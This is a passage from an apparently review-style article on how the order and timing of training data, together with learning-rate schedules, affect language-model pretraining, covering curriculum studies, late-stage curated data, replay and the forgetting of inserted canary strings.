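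Some high-scoring text also comes from unusual sources. Medical abstracts and patents score high on age of acquisition because of their technical words, and the top of the verb-variation scale includes vocabulary lists that pair Spanish verbs with English ones. Ending a run on high-scoring text can therefore also change the kind of source the model learns from.

A gain from verb variation could come from rising difficulty, changing sources or both. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge this and suggest sorting within sources while keeping each source's share constant. ZGCM-1's developers addressed a similar problem by sorting only their general-language documents.

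### Separating the choice of text from its order

Many curricula also change which text the model sees. Suppose a developer sorts a corpus from easy to hard and keeps the best-scoring checkpoint, which comes 80% of the way through training. The released model has never seen the hardest fifth of the corpus. If that fifth was mostly junk, the improvement would come from filtering, and a shuffled run on the other four-fifths might do just as well.

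Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) compared curricula with random order in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of English web text, at a constant learning rate. They scored documents by compressibility, vocabulary variety, readability, length, tokens per word, and perplexity under another model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is higher for text that the model predicts poorly.

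Five of the six curricula, each sorting the same 10 billion tokens strictly by one measure, led the shuffled baseline for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, and then the lead narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary gave a best score 1.8% above the baseline's and needed 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by perplexity did well early and then declined, perhaps because the least predictable text was often damaged.

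The result was different for sorting by readability, which started below the baseline and gradually caught up. Zhang and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for easier text. They describe sorting in ascending order and don't mention reversing it for this measure. If they used ascending order here too, this curriculum ran from hard to easy.

For three curricula that peaked before the end of training, the team shuffled the text that the model had seen up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it. This model beat the random baseline but did worse than the one trained on the same text in its original order, so both filtering and ordering seem to have helped. The comparison covers only three curricula, which the team picked because they had peaked early, so the ordered runs may have been partly lucky at those checkpoints.

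A second set of experiments mixed selection with ordering from the start. Zhang and colleagues divided a large pool of text into ten equal groups by difficulty and drew a set amount from each in turn. With $T$ tokens in total and $N$ groups, linear pacing takes $T/N$ from every group, while quadratic pacing takes

$$t_i = T\,\frac{(i+1)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(j+1)^2}$$

from group $i$. With ten groups, the hardest tenth of the pool then supplies about 24% of the training text and the easiest less than 1%. A shuffled baseline contains about 10% of each. Sorting by readability with quadratic pacing finished 1.6% above the baseline, but that result cannot show whether the order or the different text was responsible. Linear pacing keeps the proportions equal. With it, the model sorted by compression reached the baseline's best score in 39.5% fewer steps.

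The most practically relevant design used a curriculum only for the first 10 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion new tokens in random order, which the baseline also received. The model that started with text sorted by vocabulary finished up to 3.5% ahead, and an extended run was still about 3.1 points ahead at 100 billion tokens. Since the later text was shuffled for both models, a recency effect can't explain the gap. The gap could be a lasting effect of the early order, which would favour Hubinger's high path dependence. However, the shuffled baseline had almost stopped improving even though its data had doubled, which is unusual for such a small model. A constant learning rate that was poorly suited to the baseline might produce the same gap.

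Some of the benchmarks were also too hard for these models. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19% on ARC Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%, and 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Differences in scores on such tests are weak evidence of what a model has learned, yet they count towards the average. The team repeated six settings twice more and found that the gains held on average. But it had chosen these settings because they did well in the first run, and the three-run averages include that run.

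### Influence as a measure of difficulty

Schoenegger and colleagues suspected that human ideas of difficulty were the problem. They first trained a model in random order and then scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the whole corpus:

$$\phi_t(z) = \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\nabla \ell(w_t, z')\right]$$

Here $z$ is the document, $z'$ ranges over the corpus, and $w_t$ denotes the model's input embeddings (the parameters that represent each token) at checkpoint $t$. The gradients are normalised so that long documents don't score higher just because they are long. A typical document scores higher than an outlier because training on it also helps the model predict other documents.

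They tested 14 orderings on three corpora of about 10 million words, mostly in ten passes. The models had about 100 million parameters. Some followed the Llama design and predicted the next token, and the others followed RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words. The headline gains over random order, averaged over several groups of benchmarks, were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama.

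The RoBERTa result cannot be attributed to order alone, because that curriculum discarded the least influential half of the documents in each pass and repeated the rest to keep the number of words constant. In the Llama versions of the same curriculum, this filtering raised the share of speech to children from about half of the documents in the corpus to over 90% of the remaining examples.

The baseline for this result was also weak. The randomly ordered RoBERTa model scored 46.6%, the lowest of the six random baselines, and all 13 alternatives beat it, including some that sorted in opposite directions. A curriculum that moved from children's speech to written English gained 11.77 points, and sorting by vocabulary gained 10.97. An unlucky or badly tuned baseline is probably part of the reason such different curricula gained about the same amount, and the team trained only one model per setting.

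The Llama experiment comes closer to a test of order, because its curriculum presented the whole corpus in each pass, sorted from low influence to high. But its random-order baseline had a higher loss on held-out text at the end of training than at the beginning, which the team takes as a sign that training had diverged. Part of the 4.62-point gain may therefore be due to the baseline's failure rather than the curriculum.

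Sorting from low to high influence did not consistently beat sorting from high to low. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit might come from grouping similar documents in the same batch rather than from any progression. They also shuffled documents within blocks of 1,000, with no reliable effect. But each batch held 2,048 sequences, so much of this shuffling must have happened within a single batch, where order makes no difference.

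### Ending on high-scoring text

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, kept the set of documents fixed and moved selected portions to the beginning or end of training. They trained models of 160 million parameters on 1 billion tokens from each of two web corpora, using quality scores that other researchers had already computed. For FineWeb-Edu, the score estimates a page's educational value, so a high score means better text but not necessarily harder text.

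The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Order of the documents | FineWeb-Edu | QuRatedPajama |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.09 | 35.60 |
| Highest-scoring tenth first | 37.10 | 35.54 |
| Lowest-scoring tenth first | 37.29 | 36.08 |
| Highest-scoring tenth last | 37.53 | 36.46 |
| Lowest-scoring tenth last | 36.93 | 34.21 |
| Lowest tenth first, highest tenth last | 38.28 | 36.53 |
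| Highest tenth first, lowest tenth last | 37.12 | 34.53 |
| Highest tenth split between start and end | 38.33 | 36.83 |

Every ordering that ended on high-scoring text beat random order on both corpora, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Putting the best text first made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues note that when the amount of data is fixed, using the best text early leaves worse text for the end.

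The learning rate does not explain the contrast between the start and end of the run. At the stated batch size and sequence length, a run on 1 billion tokens lasts about 3,800 steps. The rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve, and averaged roughly a tenth of its peak over both the first and last tenths of the run. The parameters therefore moved in small steps in both tenths, but 90% of training followed the first tenth and none followed the last, which fits a recency effect.

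Three shuffled runs on FineWeb-Edu with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. At that noise level, the formula for $\delta$ implies that a single run of each ordering could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 points. However, when the highest-scoring tenth of the data was already at the end, moving the lowest-scoring tenth to the front added 0.75 points on FineWeb-Edu but only 0.07 on QuRatedPajama. Either the two corpora respond very differently or single runs vary more than the three seeds suggest.

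Strict sorting from low to high scored 37.61 on FineWeb-Edu, half a point above random order. It also caused forgetting, as the model's perplexity on the lowest-scoring tenth fell during the first 30% of training, then rose in the second half, when that kind of text no longer appeared.

Dai and colleagues reduced this by folding the sorted list. With two folds and documents ranked 1 to 6, the model reads 1, 3, 5 and then 2, 4, 6, so it goes from low to high twice and reads each document once. Two folds raised the score to 38.19. Twenty folds gave 37.06 and a hundred gave 36.97, about the same as random order, as one would expect when every stretch of training contains nearly the whole range of scores. Reversing every other fold brought a small further gain and removed the sudden jumps from high-scoring to low-scoring text, which had caused spikes in gradient size.

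Strict sorting also puts similar documents into the same batch. Shuffling within windows of 5,000 documents improved the strictly sorted curriculum from 37.61 to 38.20, but added only 0.13 and 0.03 points to the best folded orderings. This conflicts with the suggestion that curricula work because they group similar examples, at least for a single pass over a billion tokens.

The team then combined these ideas into two orderings that rise overall but revisit lower-scoring text along the way. It chose their settings on the small runs and carried them over to models of 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. These larger runs are stronger evidence than the small ones because the team didn't use them to choose the settings. Both orderings beat random order at every size and on both corpora, by between 0.4 and 3.5 points, and the gain did not steadily shrink as the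 models grew. Dai and colleagues also extrapolate the gains to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but that is more than 200 times the size of their largest model and 300 times their token count.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what they compare as well as in what they find.

| Study | Parameters | Training text | Runs per ordering | Is the text the same in every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
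| Elgaar and Amiri | 14M–410M, one comparison at 1B | 300B tokens, one pass | Three at the two smallest sizes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5B, with tests at 1B and 3B | Mostly 10B–40B tokens, up to 100B | Three for six chosen settings | Only with strict sorting |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | About 100M | About 10M words, mostly ten passes | One | Not for the largest RoBERTa gain |
| Dai and colleagues | 160M–1.7B | 1B or 50B tokens, one pass | Three for random order, one for most others | Yes |

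The benefit of a curriculum can shrink or grow with longer training. In Zhang and colleagues' strictly sorted runs, most curricula led early and the lead then shrank, much as one would expect from Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's result on short training budgets. In Elgaar and Amiri's runs, the orderings performed alike early and differed only later, because random order had begun to fail in small models. At 10 billion tokens, the first set of runs would show a benefit and the second almost none.

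Findings also differ on whether the gains persist in larger models. The stability gains faded by 410 million parameters, but Dai and colleagues still found accuracy gains at 1.7 billion, and Zhang and colleagues found a 2% gain at 3 billion. These findings are compatible if the gains have different causes. A small output head constrains a model less as the model grows, but ending on better text could help a model of any size. Zhang and colleagues used their curriculum only as a warmup before shuffled training, so their gain would need another explanation.

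"Difficulty" also means something different in each study. A high score means varied verbs in one study, educational value in another and typical gradients in a third. Only Elgaar and Amiri checked their scores against the loss of the models they trained, and the source of the text explained part of the match. A curriculum that ends on educational pages is more like a developer's late stage of curated data than like Elman's progression from simple to complex sentences.

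A strict order removes variety from each batch and leaves early text unrepeated for a long time. Forgetting can therefore cancel a curriculum's gains from progression. A moderate version may beat both random order and a full sort, as two folds did for Dai and colleagues, and a test of only those two extremes would miss this. Since most teams tried many curricula and reported the best, some of them probably won because of run-to-run noise.

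### What a fair test at scale would need

The runs should use identical training sequences, cut once before any sorting, as Elgaar and Amiri did. The team should compare final checkpoints, because choosing each run's best checkpoint favors noisy runs, and a sorted run's best checkpoint may come before it has trained on the whole corpus.

The experiment should also vary difficulty and source separately. One curriculum would sort the whole corpus by difficulty, and another would sort within each source while keeping each source's share constant. Each would need a reversed version and a version that cuts the sorted list into blocks and presents them in random order. The shuffled blocks would still group similar text together, but without a trend in difficulty. If they did as well as the ascending order, grouping would be the cause, and if they did no better than random order, the trend would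 matter.

The learning-rate schedule needs equal care, because late text influences the model more at a high rate than at a low one. Tuning the schedule only for shuffled data could handicap a curriculum, and tuning it only for the curriculum would produce the weak baselines described above. The team would also need benchmarks on which the models score well above chance, and held-out text from every source to detect forgetting that an average across sources would hide.

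This design has seven orderings: random order and three versions of each of the two sorting methods. With three seeds per ordering, it takes 21 runs. Elgaar and Amiri's 1-billion-parameter runs each took about 5,700 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so the whole test would need roughly 120,000 hours before any tuning. Beam's pretraining used about 4 million hours on newer and faster processors. A large developer would have enough compute for the test at 1 billion parameters, but would still have to repeat it at several larger sizes, because some effects in the existing experiments had vanished by 410 million.

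## Experiments that save the best data for the end

Testing the common practice of saving curated text for the end takes less compute than testing a full curriculum, because many short runs can branch from one checkpoint. If a model improves in such a test, the cause may be that the curated text came late, but it may also be a larger amount of curated text, the text's question-and-answer format, or its similarity to the benchmark.

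### Early results and trial anneals

In *Does your data spark joy?* (2024), Blakeney, Paul and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and raised the share of small, specialised datasets near the end. Compared with keeping the base mixture throughout, this raised scores by up to 6.9 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 8.3 on GSM8K and 6.2 on HumanEval. Enriching the last 10% to 20% of the run gave the best balance between benchmark scores and general language modelling. The enriched runs also contained more specialised text in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its timing from the effect of its amount.

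In a narrower test for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added the training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, to the annealing stage. Scores on held-out questions rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. The larger model had probably already learned most of what the smaller one learned from these questions, so late gains at 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to gains at the largest sizes. The added data was also about as close to the tests as possible without including the test questions.

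Meta also used short annealing runs to judge datasets. Starting from a half-trained 8B model, it lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the dataset under test. The Allen Institute ran smaller trials for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. For Olmo 3, it compared a run that included candidate data with a web-only run of the same length, which separates the effect of the candidate data from the effect of further training. Each run used 10 billion tokens, about 0.2% as many as the 7B model's pretraining.

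Trial anneals have limits even as a way of choosing data. The candidate dataset makes up half of the trial's data, but all the mathematical sources made up only 19% of Olmo 3's final mid-training mixture. A dataset that helps at a 50% share may do little at 4%. Picking the best of 80 trials also exaggerates the winner's value, as it does with data orders. The Olmo team's later trials of complete mixtures guarded against both problems but still put all the curated data last.

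### Moving a fixed supply of mathematics

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) comes much closer to testing the effect of data's position in training. Its more than 250 experiments kept the amount of curated text fixed while varying when the text arrived and when the learning rate fell.

The team first trained the main model, which has 630 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. Every later run continued from that checkpoint for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 10%, 25% or 48% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and the rest were new web text. No run repeated any of the FineMath data.

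Let $T$ be the length of the continuation, $\alpha$ the share of mathematics in it as a whole, and $\gamma_{\text{end}}$ the share in the final batches. In the two-stage schedule, the model sees only web text until

$$t_0 = T\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

and then a fixed mixture. With a 10% supply, ending on pure mathematics means using all of it in the last 1,000 steps. Ending on a 20% share means spreading it over the last 5,000, with web text as replay. In the gradual schedule, the share rises in a straight line from zero, which takes twice as long for the same supply.

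The team crossed these data schedules with different learning-rate schedules. The learning rate either stayed constant or fell linearly to a fiftieth of its peak, and the team varied the length of the decay. The table gives the loss on held-out mathematics (lower is better) for the 10% supply.

| When the model sees the mathematics | When the learning rate falls | Loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
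| Evenly over all 10,000 steps | Throughout | 1.620 |
| Last 5,000 steps, as 20% of each batch | Throughout | 1.611 |
| Last 1,000 steps, alone | Throughout | 1.679 |
| Last 1,000 steps, alone | Never | 1.542 |
| Last 1,000 steps, alone | Over those 1,000 steps | 1.539 |
| Last 1,000 steps, alone | Over the last 400 steps | 1.516 |
| Last 2,000 steps, with a rising share | Over the last 400 steps | 1.520 |

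When the learning rate fell throughout training, saving the mathematics for the end gave the worst result. At a constant rate, the ranking reversed, and loss was lower when the mathematics came later and in purer form. This held for all three amounts of mathematics data. With the falling rate, the best final share of mathematics rose from 20% to 40% to 70% as the amount grew, while with the constant rate it was always 100%.

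The average learning rate for mathematical tokens explains much of the reversal. Under the full decay, it was about 7% of the peak when the mathematics filled the last 1,000 steps, 27% when it was spread over the last 5,000, and 51% when it was spread over all 10,000. Mathematics in the last 1,000 steps could therefore hardly change the parameters. Spreading it over all 10,000 steps gave a slightly worse loss than spreading it over the last 5,000, despite the higher rate, presumably because more web text came after the mathematics.

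The team repeated six configurations twice with different or reordered data, and the standard deviations were between 0.0001 and 0.002. The gap between the best and worst placements under full decay was far larger, at 0.068. With the 48% supply, results for the best final share and the next one tested differed by only 0.0016, so the exact optimum means little. All the repeats started from one checkpoint, so they do not measure variation between independently pretrained models.

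The learning-rate schedule affected the loss more than the placement of the mathematics data did. With that data always in the last 1,000 steps, changing only the schedule changed the loss by 0.163, more than twice as much as moving the data did under the full decay.

### When to start lowering the rate

If late data needs a high learning rate, and a model also needs a low rate at the end to average out noise, the decay should start some time after the curated data arrives. The team tested this in 19 scans, each comparing several decay lengths on a fixed data schedule. In all 19, the best decay tested started after the mathematics data was introduced, and it beat both a constant rate and a decay that started at the same time as the mathematics data.

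For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay covered the last 40% of the mathematical stretch in the two-stage schedule and the last 20% in the gradual one. The gradual stretch is twice as long, so both decays lasted the same number of steps. For a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the figures were 20% and 10%. These stayed the same when the team replaced mathematics with Python code and when it started from earlier checkpoints, though it tried fewer decay lengths in those tests.

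Neither data schedule was consistently better. In the mixture-of-experts model, switching abruptly to mathematics briefly disrupted the router, which assigns tokens to experts. A measure of uneven assignment jumped and took about 80 steps to settle. The gradual schedule avoided this jump. It finished slightly ahead after a continuation of 4 billion tokens and slightly behind after one of 10 billion.

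These results concern loss on mathematics alone. Under the full decay, moving mathematics later raised the loss on both mathematics and web text. With a constant learning rate or a decay matched to the mathematics, moving it later generally lowered the loss on mathematics but raised the loss on web text. A developer who cares about both would place mathematics earlier than is best for mathematics alone.

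### A theorem about late data

The team also analysed a simplified model in which plain gradient descent minimises a quadratic loss. In this model, web text and mathematics both train some parameter directions, only mathematics trains others, and only web text trains the rest. Noise in the web-text gradients still disturbs the parameters along the mathematics-only directions, and only later training on mathematics can correct this.

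Let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of mathematics at time $t$ and $\eta(t)$ the learning rate. The learning rate summed over the mathematics still to come after time $s$ is

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

For a mathematical direction with curvature $\lambda$, starting error $\theta_0$ and gradient noise of variance $\nu$, the expected final loss is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta_0^2\, e^{-2\lambda R(0)} + \frac{h\lambda\nu}{2}\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\, e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds$$

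where $h$ is the time between steps. The first term is what the model has not yet learned. The second is the noise from every earlier step, reduced by the mathematics that came after it.

With a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ depends only on the amount of mathematics, so the first term is the same for every order. Putting all the mathematics last makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every $s$, which minimizes the second term. This proves the first part of the theorem, that the best schedule at a constant rate is an abrupt switch to pure mathematics at the end.

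The second part covers a learning rate that falls linearly, $\eta(t) = \eta_{\max} - ct/T$. The abrupt switch is no longer optimal if $c$ is large enough and the supply of mathematics data is small enough. The exact conditions are two inequalities, which together mean that the learning rate has already dropped below $4^{-1/3}$ of its peak, or about 63%, when the final block would begin.

A short calculation shows where this number comes from. The value of a step on mathematics at time $t$, just before the final block, is proportional to the learning rate times the noise that has built up so far, plus a contribution from unlearned material that only strengthens the case for an earlier start. Ignoring that contribution, write $N(t) = \int_0^t \eta(s)^2\,ds$ for the noise. Moving a little mathematics from just after the switch at $t_0$ to just before it pays if $\eta N$ is falling there. The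 rate falls by $c/T$ per unit of time while the noise grows by $\eta^2$, so the condition is

$$\frac{c}{T}\,N(t_0) > \eta(t_0)^3$$

With the linear decay, $N(t_0) = T\left(\eta_{\max}^3 - \eta(t_0)^3\right)/(3c)$. Substituting this gives $\eta(t_0)^3 < \eta_{\max}^3/4$, which is the 63% threshold.

In the experiments with full decay, the learning rate at the start of a pure final block would have been about 12%, 26% and 49% of its peak for the three supplies. All are below the threshold, and a mixture did beat the pure block each time. The spread between the best and worst placements shrank from 0.068 to 0.031 to 0.007 as the learning rate at the switch got closer to the threshold.

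The third part of the theorem gives the best schedule under the same decay for long runs, with the curvatures following a power law. Training starts with web text only and ends with mathematics only. In between, the share of mathematics is

$$\gamma(t) = C\,\eta(t)^{-2(b-1)/(b+1)}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $b > 1$ depends on the power law. If $b = 2$, the share rises by a factor of about 1.6 each time the learning rate halves. A separate theorem covers the timing of the decay. For an abrupt switch, a small supply of mathematics and a long run, the best decay starts after the switch, because the first steps on mathematics need a high rate to clear the noise left by the long stretch of web text.

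Like the earlier theoretical models, this one assumes fixed features and plain gradient descent. It also assumes that training on web text never moves the mathematical directions the wrong way. In Zhu and colleagues' model, where good data differs only in being less noisy, a lower effective step size can also remove the advantage of putting that data last. The two models agree with the experiments on this point despite their different assumptions.

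### Cosine schedules and late data

Other teams have met the same problem, including Luo, Sun and colleagues in their 2026 conference paper, *How learning rate decay wastes your best data in curriculum-based LLM pretraining*. According to the summary in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, they sorted data by quality and found that a strong learning rate decay reduced the benefit of good examples at the end. They proposed a milder final decay or averaging several models. A third remedy is to change when the decay starts.

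In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili tested all four combinations of two learning-rate schedules, cosine and warmup-stable-decay (WSD), and two data plans, an unchanged mixture and one with a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training. WSD with more curated text scored best, averaging 38.10 across six benchmarks. Cosine with more curated text scored slightly below plain cosine. In a separate comparison with no late change in data, cosine, linear and WSD schedules finished with almost the same loss and similar benchmark scores.

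The small drop under cosine could be noise, since the team reports no repeat runs. Li and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for that. The average learning rates support this conjecture. A cosine schedule that falls to a tenth of its peak, as in the schedules the report illustrates, averages about 11% of the peak over the last 10% of training. A straight-line drop from the peak to the same floor over the same period averages 55%.

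These results help explain why developers treat the learning rate so differently at the boundaries between stages. Gao and colleagues never lowered Loopie's learning rate, which avoided wasting their late data but gave up the benefit of a final cooldown. The evidence favours a schedule between theirs and a full cosine decay, at least for models of these sizes.

### Replay

Replay usually protects what a model already knows. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve the new skill. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, mostly web text, with 4 million tokens from a target domain (mathematics, code or instructions). They put the target text at the end and repeated it up to 64 times.

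They measured improvements as data efficiency. They fitted the reference method's loss against the number of target tokens as $L(D) = aD^b + c$, then used the curve to find how many tokens the reference method would need to match each result. The data efficiency of one method over another is the ratio of these token counts, so an efficiency of 2 means the weaker method would need twice as much target data to match the stronger one. Because loss falls slowly as data grows, a modest improvement in loss can mean a large gain in data efficiency.

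In the version that imitates fine-tuning, with a separate cosine schedule for the last stage, mixing web text into that stage gave efficiencies of 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In the version that imitates mid-training, with one WSD schedule over the whole run, the figures were 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53. (A figure caption in the paper assigns the two largest numbers to mathematics instead of instructions.)

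This seems to contradict the runs with 630 million parameters, in which replay helped only when the learning rate fell throughout. The timing of the decay probably explains part of the difference. Kotha and Liang's mid-training runs had 1,024 steps, and 32 passes over the target text took up only the last 32, or 3% of training. The learning rate fell over the last 10%, so it was down to about 31% of its peak when training on the target text began. If web text makes up three-quarters of the last stage, the stage grows to 128 steps and starts before the decay. The average learning rate for target text then rises from about 16% of the peak to about 60%.

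This explanation doesn't apply to the fine-tuning version, where the last stage had its own cosine learning-rate schedule. That schedule lengthened with the stage, so replay left the average learning rate for target text unchanged. Kotha and Liang offer two other explanations. One is that the loss spikes in the first steps after an abrupt change of data, and replay softens the change or gives the model longer to recover. The other is that a model can overfit a small sample. The second seems especially plausible here, because 4 million tokens are about one batch, and without replay the model would train on that batch repeatedly. They reproduced the effect in a linear regression, where mixing in old data reduced overfitting, though tuning a standard penalty on large parameters worked better.

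The advice on when to start the decay also differs. With the target text at the end, Kotha and Liang found that the best decay took up 5–10% of training, so it started before the target text arrived. The larger runs did better with a decay that started after it arrived. The theory behind the later start assumes a long run with no repetition, and Kotha and Liang's runs had only 1,024 steps and made 32 passes. A developer with billions of curated tokens is closer to the larger runs, while one with a few million tokens of a rare language is closer to Kotha and Liang's.

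They tested the rare case on finished 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replaying general instruction data while fine-tuning on records of web browsing raised accuracy by up to 4.5% over a baseline of 32.86%. Replaying general web text while training on 200 million tokens of Basque improved a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

Kotha and Liang's wider search also gives the clearest evidence against saving all the target text for the end. They had a small supply of this text, which they repeated, and they allowed some of it into the first stage of training. The best schedule's efficiency relative to their mid-training baseline was 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions, well above what replay alone achieved, but it stayed at 1.53 for code. Replay no longer helped when three-quarters of the target text came early. For mathematics and instructions, the worst schedule they tried used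 no replay and put all the target text last.

### Which subjects gain from a late stage

Web text already contains plenty of ordinary prose, so a special stage should matter most for text that looks different from it. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding five kinds of data to the later part of pretraining, then fine-tuning each model on four tasks. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's loss after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds.

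| Fine-tuning task | Web text only | With code (20%) | With mathematics (12%) | With instructions (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 | 2.174 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.942 |
| General chat (LIMA) | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 | 3.316 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 | 1.856 |

Code data improved coding results and mathematics data improved mathematics results, but neither had almost any effect on the other tasks. Higher-quality web pages and a collection of general questions and answers made almost no difference to any of the four tasks.

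Liu and colleagues measured how much closer each dataset's mix of tokens was to that of the fine-tuning data, compared with ordinary web text. This difference correlated strongly with the gain (0.869 for the 70-million-parameter model). The measure ignores token order, so it mostly detects shared vocabulary. The result supports the idea that a late stage prepares the model for post-training, but it also means that a model gains most from training on data similar to its next task.

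Liu and colleagues compared a mixture with 20% code from early in training against a late switch to 100% code. For the 160-million-parameter model, the loss after fine-tuning on Python was 2.134 with the mixture and 2.219 with the switch, so they recommend keeping some general data. But the mixture started after 12.6 billion of the 128 billion training tokens and the switch after 83 billion, and the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. If the rate fell to zero, code in the mixture was trained on at an average of about 45% of the peak rate, and code after the switch at about 10%. The switched model saw about twice as many code tokens, but its summed learning rate on code was less than half as large. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the general data helped.

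Liu and colleagues also varied the starting point and the share of code together. Starting early with 80% code gave the best results, but starting after 105 billion tokens with 80% code did much worse than starting then with 10%. They suggest a "plasticity window", after which a model's internal representations become too rigid to adapt. But on a cosine schedule, the learning rate after 105 billion tokens is only about 8% of its peak, so the window may partly reflect the schedule. In the runs with a constant learning rate, mathematics worked best when it came late, even though those models had already trained on 200 billion tokens. A test of plasticity would have to hold the learning rate constant and vary only the starting point.

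### Order against dose, format and closeness to the tests

The runs with a fixed supply of mathematics allow a rough comparison between the effects of data order and data amount. At the start of the continuation, the model's loss on mathematics was 2.147. Spreading 2.1 billion mathematical tokens evenly over the continuation, with the learning rate falling throughout, reduced the loss to 1.620. The best combination of placement and learning rate decay reduced it to 1.516. Improving the placement and schedule together therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total fall, and the rest came from adding mathematics and lowering the learning rate.

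That sixth is still worth a good deal of data. Spreading 5.2 billion mathematical tokens evenly, with the learning rate falling throughout, gave a loss of 1.510, so well-timed mathematics did nearly as well with two-fifths of the supply. But part of this advantage comes from the schedule, and the team did not test an even spread with a short final decay. A fairer comparison is possible at the largest supply, where the team tuned the decay for several placements. Moving from a 60% share of mathematics over the last 8,000 steps to pure mathematics over the last 4,800 lowered the loss from 1.404 to 1.369. Changing only the order therefore lowered the loss by about 0.035, while nearly doubling the supply of mathematics, from 25% to 48%, lowered it by 0.058.

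All of this happened within the last 9% of the run, after 200 billion tokens of pretraining on web text alone, so data spread "evenly" over that stage still came late in the run. Kotha and Liang's results suggest that a model might do better with some mathematics from the beginning, which Olmo 3 and Beam had.

Data format may explain more of the reported benchmark gains than data order does. Li and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint through the same 50,000 steps of decay on the same curated text, except that 7% of one model's data was instruction text.

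| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |

The GSM8K score more than doubled. If each batch held 4 million tokens, as in the released model, the instruction data came to about 14 billion tokens, or half a percent of all the tokens the model had been trained on. That data is more likely to have raised MMLU by 7 points by teaching the model how to answer such questions than by teaching it new facts. The fall on HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, fits this explanation, but the two released models that Li and colleagues trained in the same way differ in the opposite direction on that test. Li and colleagues say that instruction data "inflates benchmark scores", and they released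 both models so that others could judge the effect.

Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that their 5% of instruction data made almost no difference to loss after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning supplies its own instructions, so a model that has already learned the format gains little from them. The two studies used different data and measures, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer who compares base models on benchmarks may credit a late stage with a gain that post-training would have provided anyway.

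Scores can also jump for no visible reason. Between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, the Index model's MMLU score rose from about 26 to 33, although the mixture and learning rate stayed the same. Li and colleagues can't explain the rise. If they had introduced curated data at that point, they could easily have credited it with the improvement, so before-and-after scores from a single run are weak evidence that a late stage helps. Their two branches from one checkpoint avoid this problem. A third run, with the same instruction data spread throughout, would have shown how much of the 7-point gain from that data depended on adding it last.

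## What trained models forget and what traces of order they keep

Benchmark scores show whether a data order helped, but they average over everything a model has learned. Other studies track particular pieces of data by inserting known text at a known training step, measuring how well later checkpoints predict it, and searching the finished model's internal activity for signs of when each piece appeared in training.

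### How long a passage stays in memory

Early work treated forgetting as a privacy question. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted random strings, called canaries, into training and then tried to pick them out from a large set $S$ of similar strings. If the model gives the inserted string the $r$-th lowest loss in the set, its exposure is

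$$\log_2 |S| - \log_2 r$$

An exposure of 10 means the canary ranks in roughly the top thousandth of candidates, while chance gives an exposure of about 1. In a 110-million-parameter language model making one pass over web text, canaries reached an exposure of 2 and fell back to chance within 10,000 steps. In a speech recogniser that saw each canary 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the canaries stopped appearing, and to about 2 after another 40,000. The models forgot repeated and unusual examples more slowly.

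Whether a training example counts as forgotten depends partly on what the tester knows. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small image classifier and gave the tester the entire dataset and the exact order of the batches. The tester could simulate training with and without the example, and still identified it about 97% of the time long after the model had last seen it. Without that knowledge, the signal faded steadily. The randomness of the later batches hides the early example's effect on the parameters without necessarily removing it. They also constructed a clustering problem with several possible solutions, where one early outlier determines which solution the algorithm reaches and no amount of later data changes that outcome.

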